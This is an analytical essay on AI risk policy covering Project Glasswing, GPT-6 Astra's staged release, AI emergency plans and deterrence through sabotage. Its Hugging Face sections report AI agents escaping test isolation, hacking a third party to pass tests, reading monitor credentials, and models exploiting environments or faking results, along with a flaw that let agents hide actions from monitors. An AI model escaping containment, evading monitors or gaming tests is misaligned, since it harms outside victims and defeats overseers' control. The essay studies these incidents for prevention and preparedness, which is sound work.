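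A government preparing for AI misuse needs some idea of how prepared it already is. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring three things. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make harm worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond in the immediate aftermath, for example by deploying emergency teams and installing patches quickly. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security specialists and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

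They tried the framework on Australia with public data. The results suggested that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of chemical and biological purchases, and the government's own cybersecurity. They gave no overall score because they had no standard of adequate resilience to compare Australia with. They found a useful international index for health emergencies but none for cybersecurity. Some of the suggested measures are also loose. For example, the number of people in a country who use GitHub, a code-sharing site, is weak evidence of whether a rural hospital can get an expert on the phone during an attack. For now, the framework is more useful as a checklist than as a way to decide whether a country is ready for a particular model's release.

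### What a few months of delay can achieve

The longer a capability takes to spread, the more a country can do beforehand. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about four months. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. A capability takes a couple of years to reach a laptop, but people can use it much sooner by renting powerful chips to run an open-weight model.

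Suppose that defenders fix half of the remaining weaknesses in their systems every h months, and that the buffer lasts b months. The share of weaknesses left at the end is

2^(−b/h)

If h is three months, 40% of the weaknesses are left after four months and 20% after seven.

| How fast defenders fix weaknesses | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half every month | 6% | 1% | Almost none |
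| Half every 3 months | 40% | 20% | 6% |
| Half every 6 months | 63% | 45% | 25% |
| Half every year | 79% | 67% | 50% |
| Nothing fixed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the delay protects people from attackers only while it lasts. Only the ratio of b to h matters, so working twice as fast has the same effect as having twice as much time.

The table also shows how prevention and preparedness affect each other. Extending the delay from four months to seven achieves nothing lasting if nobody fixes anything. It lets defenders fix another 18% of the original weaknesses if they fix half of those remaining every six months, and another 20% if they do so every three months. If they fix half every month, the extension adds only about 5%, because few weaknesses remain after four months. Delay and repair are therefore complements while repair is slow, and become substitutes once defenders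 have fixed most of the weaknesses (about 63% in this formula). Few real defenders are likely to fix that many in four months, so restricting models and strengthening defences should usually make each other more valuable.

Fixing most of a system's weaknesses can remove a smaller share of the risk, since an attacker may need only one way in. Suppose a hospital's network has ten flaws, and an attacker has a 30% chance of finding and using each of them. The chance that at least one works is 97%. If the staff fix eight, the chance is still 51%, so fixing 80% of the flaws only about halves the risk. This is one reason for staff to spend some of their time on backups and recovery plans, which help however the attacker gets in.

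The buffer can also be longer than the gap between models, because it starts when people foresee a capability, before a company achieves it. By 2024 two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, were funding work to protect infrastructure from AI that could find software flaws. Defenders therefore had at least two years' warning of the model that tested the idea in 2026.

### Project Glasswing

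On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious software flaws, and ways to exploit them, without human help. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it to the public, because it expected such capabilities to spread soon to people who might not use them safely. The developer Simon Willison was among the outsiders who agreed with the decision, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

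Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It was sensible to choose companies whose software almost everyone uses, because one repair at Microsoft or Apple protects a great many people.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported after the first month that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

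Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which is free for anyone to use and often depends on volunteers. Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms checked many of the results, and Anthropic reported confirmed flaws to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many of the reported flaws had been patched by 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November.

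| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

In June the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that the data looked odd. He considered Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem because outsiders had to take the company's word (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. It had also explained in May that it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public. By November those 90 days had passed for the flaws it reported in the spring, so the explanation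 no longer applied to them.

Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, roughly 61% of those flaws were still open more than five months later. If maintainers had fixed half of the remaining flaws every three months, as in the earlier example, the figure would have been about 29%. Anthropic may have missed some patches, because maintainers do not always announce them. However, a patch protects only the people who install it.

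Maintainers lacked time more than information. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Companies that paid their own engineers did better, patching more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that the hard part of resilience is organising and paying for ordinary work. Glasswing's best tool was for finding flaws, which was no longer the bottleneck.

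In October Anthropic let maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). This removed a queue at Anthropic but gave the maintainers more to check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 25 he had assessed by early November, 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones.

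The harshest assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual flaws, well below the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. It also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and doubted that the danger was as great as Anthropic had claimed. The gap between the two counts of fixes needs explaining, but by either count most of the reported flaws remain open. The small number of flaws used in attacks is weaker evidence, because one would expect it whether the danger was exaggerated or the restriction had kept the model away from attackers.

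From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers only 30 days before it discloses serious flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The pressure of a shorter deadline may speed up repairs that someone has been putting off, but if a project has one overworked volunteer, attackers may just learn of the flaw sooner. Publishing the genomes of unknown viruses raised the same problem.

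### Who was left out

The first group of partners included few organisations from power, water or healthcare. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries and said that these industries were now better represented. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which is reasonable for access to a dangerous model, but the organisations with the weakest security are the least able to meet them. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals and small government agencies among those most at risk, and call Glasswing important but insufficient.

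Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that the Dutch government also raised concerns in May about a model that could assemble a complete attack by itself. By then Anthropic had begun to let partners share their findings with regulators and maintainers. This helped organisations without access to the model, although a small hospital would benefit more from having someone to act on a warning than from the warning itself.

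Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. At that scale, restriction and preparedness conflict directly. Suppose each organisation with access has a one in 10,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use the model. The chance of at least one such misuse is 0.5% a year with 50 organisations, 2% with 200, and practically certain with 100,000. These numbers are only an illustration, and Anthropic can cut off an account that someone misuses, which it could not do with published weights. But a company cannot give a model to everyone who needs it for defence without also giving it to some who would misuse it. It has to rely increasingly on safeguards within the model, and in June Anthropic said that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

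### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

Three months later, OpenAI chose to rely on safeguards. On 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Two days later it began releasing the model, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers. OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers can use the full capabilities, and OpenAI plans to widen access gradually through a programme called Daybreak.

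Anthropic had withheld a whole model, whereas OpenAI withheld one set of skills. OpenAI's approach lets far more people use the model for ordinary work. It is less helpful to a small organisation that wants to test its own defences, because the safeguards may block that request too. If someone finds a way round the safeguards, it could also lead to more harm, because the model is already publicly available. It is too early to tell how much the testers' work has improved anyone's security.

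Astra also shows how quickly the capability spread. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released a model that it rated as critical three months later, less than five months after Glasswing began. This was only one rival, and the two companies' ratings are not directly comparable. But Anthropic's restriction could not have given its partners much more time than this.

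Open-weight models matter more for misuse, because their developers cannot enforce refusals or close accounts. If the UK institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag holds, an open-weight model with the skills Mythos Preview had in April was due between August and November 2026. One that matches Astra would follow between January and April 2027. Anthropic's figures suggest that most of the open-source flaws the company has reported may remain when that model arrives.

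## AI emergencies and the plans for them

Governments restrict models and strengthen defences mainly because people may misuse AI. An AI system can also do damage that nobody asked for, and its developer may have only hours to stop it. An emergency plan specifies how people will detect such an event, whom they must tell, who may order a shutdown, how to carry it out, and how to recover.

A plan for an AI emergency can serve as prevention or as preparedness, depending on when it takes effect. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, starts trying to get out of the isolated computers where its developer is testing it. An alarm that leads someone to stop the agent before it gets out prevents an attack, but the same alarm a week later only limits the damage.

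### What the plans contain

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how well the American government could detect and respond to an AI emergency. They borrowed from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or date. Their definition of emergency preparedness includes preventing emergencies, so it covers both aims. They worked with three scenarios:

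- An AI system escapes human control after its developer uses it to speed up AI research.
- A foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model.
- Users get round the safeguards of a public model and use it to develop biological weapons.

In the first scenario, a company's previous AI system made its research two to three times faster, and the new one makes it ten times faster. Tests suggest the new system can find flaws in the software that contains it, and the testers doubt they could tell if it were lying. The company uses the system anyway because it fears a less cautious rival would otherwise overtake it. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in the government to contact.

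To address that last problem, Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, regular interviews with employees of the leading companies, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. They also propose an emergency unit, regular drills, and "red lines" that would trigger a response plan.

Egan, Michaels and Withers are more wary of regulation in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. They want the government to know what AI can do, to be able to change its rules quickly, and to respond well to incidents. They would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, the lead agency for AI risks. Companies would join regular exercises, and officials would review incidents to learn from them. Wasil and colleagues want inspectors inside companies,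 but Egan and colleagues would rely on voluntary arrangements, with a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case those fail.

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* makes the general case that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. The table sorts the main proposals by how they affect prevention and preparation.

| Instrument | How it helps prevention | How it helps preparedness |
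|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and interviews at AI companies | They may spot a dangerous system before the company uses it | Officials already know the system when something goes wrong |
| Hotline and protection for whistleblowers | An employee can warn of a reckless decision | News of an incident reaches officials sooner |
| Security for model weights | Thieves cannot get the model | The developer can still shut down every copy |
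| Agreed triggers and authority to stop a system | Someone stops it before it does damage | Someone cuts the damage short |
| Drills | Very little | Responders lose less time |
| Backups and replacement passwords | Not at all | Victims recover sooner |
| Review after an incident | The same failure is less likely to recur | The next response is better |

Most of these instruments serve both aims, but they depend on each other. If alarms catch a share d of dangerous events in time, and responders stop the system in a share a of those cases, the share of events they stop is

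d × a

If alarms catch 80% of events and responders act on a quarter of those alarms, the plan stops 20% of events. Perfect alarms would raise that only to 25%, while acting on three-quarters of the existing alarms would raise it to 60%. Alarms and the authority to act on them therefore make each other more valuable, and a company that spends only on better alarms may gain little.

### The attack on Hugging Face

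In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. The agents escaped their isolated environment through unknown software flaws and shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. They also broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to pass the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days and about 1,200 exchanged messages.

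Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, its own AI-assisted monitoring had flagged it. The company knew that an automated system was responsible but not whose model it was. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert about strange activity in its network. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched credentials an attacker had taken. OpenAI's technical report gives times for most of these events, which are enough to work out the main delays.

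| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI team sees the message board, late May | The alert that leads to a shutdown, 19 July | 7–8 weeks |
| Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, 16 July | 5 days |
| The announcement, 16 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | Responders start to stop the tests, the same day | 5½ hours |
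| Responders start to stop the tests, 19 July | OpenAI shuts down a last version of the model that it had missed, 29 July | 10 days |

The longest delay occurred despite alarms. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff traced it to the message board and decided the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents crashed an internal service. Engineers rebuilt the service and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen it in May.

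In the formula, d was well above zero and a was close to zero. On-call staff will often judge that an alert is probably false, and they will often be right. But if, for illustration, stopping a test costs $1 million and a real escape would cost $100 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 1%. The person on call therefore needs a rule for when to stop the test, in addition to an alarm.

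OpenAI also had a better monitoring system that it was not using on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had already used its knowledge of what the agents did to improve its monitoring.

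### What each company could stop

Once OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, it had great power to stop them, because they ran on its computers and it held the weights. By 23 July it had reported that it had shut down the whole family of models and locked away their weights, and two days later it ended all training of the main model involved. Hugging Face could only close the entry points, rebuild its machines and replace its credentials. If criminals had run an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody could have done more than take these steps.

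Hugging Face also ran into a conflict between prevention and preparedness. To reconstruct the attack, its staff had to show an AI model thousands of real attack commands. They first tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but it did not conclude that safeguards were a mistake.

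That advice suits a company with powerful computers and expert staff. For others, AI companies could approve emergency responders in advance, much as Anthropic approved the partners in Project Glasswing, and keep the safeguards in place for everyone else.

### Who was told, and when

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack. It also informed law enforcement and other government authorities, a spokesperson said in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. No general federal rule obliged it to do either, since the United States does not require AI companies to report on internal models or incidents, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

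Voluntary reporting worked fairly quickly here because the victim had already gone public. The portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was breached in June, but the Australian government did not receive a report until September. For at least two months, officials could not look for damage, warn anyone affected or fix the weakness.

Counting on victims to notice an AI incident is risky. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes how Anthropic checked more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three cases where models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic could contact had noticed nothing until it told them.

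Reporting an attack quickly helps the victim recover and can prevent the next attack. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* quotes his view that catching this in May could have prevented the July attack. That is plausible, though OpenAI saw other signs in time to act but carried on. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

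### The August reports

On 26 August OpenAI published its findings and a plan to respond better next time. Under the plan, OpenAI would define which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must take part, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI wants shutdowns in severe cases to eventually be fully automatic.

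The 30-minute rule would have made a difference on 19 July if that day's alert had counted as severe. Less than three hours after the alert went off, and well before anyone stopped the tests, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. But the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, so OpenAI would have needed the rule in June to prevent it.

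OpenAI also invited outside researchers to study how the agents behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days of work at its offices. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The review had two serious limits:

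- OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warnings of May and June and the company's response after 19 July, which matter most for an emergency plan.
- They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

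Greenblatt saw no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but he expects that to change as models improve. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents escaping tests, faking results or acting against their users' intentions.

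### Pauses after incidents

The investigation gave OpenAI a reason to change how it trained models as well as how it contained them. Training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting flaws in their environment, which can teach them to do it again. The tests made this worse because 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising when a task is impossible and stopping.

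Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had halted frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models the company meant to release. It lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, which was dealing with its own incidents, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

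On 20 September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models again. That month Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, Astra had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

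The second pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI announced this three weeks later. Before resuming, it had barred internet access and set teams of agents to try to break out of the research environment. The agents succeeded in several ways, even after the August repairs, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws they used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's claim that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

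These pauses were a form of prevention that also gave engineers time to prepare. Toner's adaptation buffer works the same way on a larger scale. The September pause was useful because people spent its eleven days looking for weaknesses. If they had just waited, the pause would only have delayed the next escape by about eleven days.

### Whether the plans only reassure

A sceptic can say that emergency plans make dangerous AI development look responsible, and that once the public hears about drills, frameworks and inspectors, it stops asking whether companies should build the systems at all. Opponents of civil defence made much the same argument about evacuation plans.

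Some arguments for planning support the sceptic's case. Egan and colleagues argue that good incident response will keep individual setbacks from causing a panic that could "set American AI back years". They think a serious accident could do to AI what Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power. Someone who thinks AI development should slow down after a serious accident would see that calming effect as a drawback. AI companies and the Trump administration have likewise promoted outside evaluation as a way to be safe without slowing down.

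Before July, OpenAI's conduct fits the sceptic's account quite well. It had an incident response plan, a safety advisory group and working alarms, but it kept the tests running. Its later conduct fits less well, because a company interested only in appearances would have given up less. In June OpenAI let a test continue after an alert about agents moving through its network, but in September it stopped training its best models because of an escape it had already contained. It also gave up a product by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, though GPT-6 Astra was already on sale.

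But the attack and the publicity around it seem to have changed OpenAI's behaviour more than any plan did. The company was still working out its escalation triggers in late August, after the first pause had begun. It also judged for itself when training could restart, so the public has to trust it about the thing in dispute.

Outside evaluators could help with that if they had enough independence. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher inside OpenAI as a trial. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, which is good evidence that such access is useful. But the terms were restrictive. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could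 remove sensitive information. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. Companies reasonably worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. That justifies removing technical details, but evaluators could still tell the public whether the repairs work.

The break-even formula gives a rough estimate of how much false confidence a plan can create before it does more harm than good. A plan that stops 20% of dangerous events and does nothing about the rest loses its benefit once false confidence leads to 25% more of them. For a plan that stops 60%, the break-even point is two and a half times as many events. OpenAI's plan as it worked in June was worth very little by this measure, so even slight overconfidence would have made it harmful. The new plan may be much better, but few outsiders can check.

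Improving a plan after each failure also requires that the failures be survivable, as Wildavsky said of trial and error in general. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, as unsure "that we will get another warning shot before it's too late". The September escape was arguably another warning, and a mild one, but her concern is still a good reason to test a shutdown procedure before an emergency.

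### The channel between the United States and China

Wasil and colleagues wanted governments to be able to talk to each other during an AI emergency, as did Egan and colleagues, who specifically included adversaries. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Reuters reported that the two countries would also hold a regular dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

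A channel like this can serve both aims. If agents escape from an American company and reach computers in China, a quick warning helps the Chinese operators limit the damage. It may also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, because an attack by runaway agents can look like deliberate sabotage. Hugging Face spent days investigating an attack without knowing whose model was behind it. A government that found the same activity in its power grid during a crisis might blame its rival sooner than that.

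Beijing would also have to believe the warning. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to claim it was an accident, so the message would be more convincing if it came before the victim complained and included evidence engineers could check. Washington can send such a message only if it knows about the escape, and no federal rule requires American companies to report one.

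## Threats of sabotage to deter AI projects

The United States and China set up their new channel for accidents, but a country may fear a rival's AI project succeeding more than it fears an accident. If only one country had superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly all intellectual work), it might be able to dominate every other country. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival powers would sabotage such a project before it could succeed, and that states would hold back because they expected this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off that the ABM Treaty was meant to preserve.

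MAIM is a form of prevention that works mostly through deterrence by denial. The sabotage could range from covertly corrupting a training run to launching a missile strike on a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will behave this way and recommend making the arrangement more stable, but a critic can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation.

### The deterrence threshold

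Suppose a state gains G if its bid for dominance succeeds and loses C if a rival sabotages it. If sabotage works with probability q, the bid is worth on average

(1 − q)G − qC

The state does better to hold back if this is negative, which is to say if

q > G / (G + C)

If G is three times C, the threshold for q is 75%. When q is 80%, the bid is worth −0.2C, so the threat deters the state. If the state then hardens its data centres and q falls to 60%, the bid is worth 0.6C and the threat no longer deters it. A state that wants to race therefore gains from hardening as long as the hardening costs less than 0.6C.

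The formula assumes that a state loses nothing by holding back. If it loses B, the threshold rises to (G + B)/(G + C).

| What the state expects if it holds back | B | Threshold when G is 3C |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 0 | 75% |
| A 20% chance that a rival sabotages it by mistake | 0.2C | 80% |
| A 50% chance of a loss as bad as sabotage | 0.5C | 87.5% |
| A loss as bad as sabotage | C | 100% |

The bottom row corresponds to an objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). The paper argues that stopping a project leaves a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a state may expect subjugation if it lets a rival succeed first. If so, threatening only the AI project would deter nobody. The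 threatener could raise C by promising to attack other targets too, but MIRI warns that this turns denial into punishment, with a much higher risk of war.

In September 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that threats can be useful even against a state determined to race. A state that expects rivals to attack its riskiest methods may choose safer ones, and the money it spends protecting itself can't go to research. This is a reasonable defence of making threats, but it claims much less than the original idea that no state would dare to race.

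### From seeing a project to disabling it

For sabotage to work, a rival has to notice the project, judge that it crosses a line, have the means to disable it, and be willing to risk the consequences. If each of these has a 90% chance, the chance of all four, q, is only 66%. For q to reach the 75% threshold, each would need a chance of about 93%.

Spies and satellites can look for chips and large data centres. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, objects that a country could also pull ahead through better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent far less than American companies spent on their best models. Observers can also mistake harmless activity for a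 threat. American analysts might think China was stockpiling chips to build superintelligence when it wanted them for a national cloud service.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, whether or not anyone threatens sabotage. That is true, but it doesn't help MAIM, because a state that expects to go unseen has little to fear from the threat. Their choice of what to watch for is a better answer. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next. They picture a huge fleet of AI systems, which would need a great many chips however good the algorithms were. Better software would shrink the data centre a state has to hide, but probably wouldn't eliminate it. The state might still disguise the work by spreading it across ordinary commercial data centres.

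A rival that can see the project must still decide when to act. Companies automate research gradually, so a state could approach a recursion in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. MIRI points out that a model built to write better software will also be better at AI research, and that even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do. It also thinks a recursion could happen too fast for a rival to respond, though Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

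They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No rival has tested that limit by taking down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a blackout. A vague limit deters less when the forbidden act is gradual and hidden, because the offender can hope that nobody will recognise it.

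Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. But this would delay the benefits of advanced AI.

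There is also disagreement about how well sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that AI projects are vulnerable. Their data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, most companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. MIRI replies that developers watch training closely and can go back to a saved version if someone corrupts it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them.

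Sabotage that only delays the leading AI project may be enough if the delay is longer than the project's lead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so sabotage that delayed American companies by six months would have closed the gap. But China would have to keep repeating the sabotage. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, the chance that three in a row succeed is only 51%.

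Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would dare to sabotage American AI projects. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues would manage the danger with an escalation ladder, starting with small covert attacks that give the rival a chance to back down. They would also put data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. These measures make the early attacks less dangerous, but small attacks slow a project without stopping it, and a government would be most afraid to order the attacks most likely to succeed.

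Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later estimated the chances of three steps for the case in which the United States leads:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gains superintelligence: 70%.
- If so, China delays American development by at least six months through sabotage: 60%.
- If that happens, the United States backs down to avoid a world war: 60%.

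Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted, and a 17% chance of a dangerous confrontation in which China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. The estimates are one analyst's guesses.

### Hardening AI projects

Hardening AI projects against sabotage can end deterrence, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their projects exposed. They compare this to the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. In this comparison, a data centre corresponds to a city rather than a missile silo, because it is what the rival threatens to destroy.

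Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fully protecting an AI project from sabotage would take so much time and effort that a state would fall behind in the race. They also regard heavy hardening as evidence of hostile intent, especially if the state has refused inspections. A rival would then have a reason to attack before the work was finished, much as it might attack a city at the start of an evacuation.

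However, a developer has good reasons to protect its models even if it isn't seeking dominance. The same paper proposes, as a nonproliferation measure, that companies guard model weights against terrorists. After its agents escaped in 2026, OpenAI cut its research environment off from the internet, which also makes a foreign cyberattack harder. An observer could easily mistake this kind of safety work for preparation to race. Criminals and runaway agents might also get into projects that states keep open to each other's sabotage.

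Delaney shows how much the advice depends on the outcome one wants. Someone who wants MAIM to work should build data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see the work being done there and can stop it with a cyberattack. Someone who would rather the United States raced ahead should harden the data centres, spread training across many sites, and threaten severe retaliation for any attack. Both groups can support research on verification and on keeping AI under control.

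### Protecting society against a rival's AI

A country can also prepare by protecting its people, infrastructure and armed forces from whatever a rival's AI might do. These protections reduce what the rival can gain by racing, to the extent that the gain comes from dominating others. They don't make the country's own AI project any harder to sabotage.

| Rival's gain from success | Threshold | If sabotage works 80% of the time | If sabotage works 60% of the time |
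|---|---|---|---|
| 3C | 75% | Deterred | Not deterred |
| 2C | 67% | Deterred | Not deterred |
| C | 50% | Deterred | Deterred |

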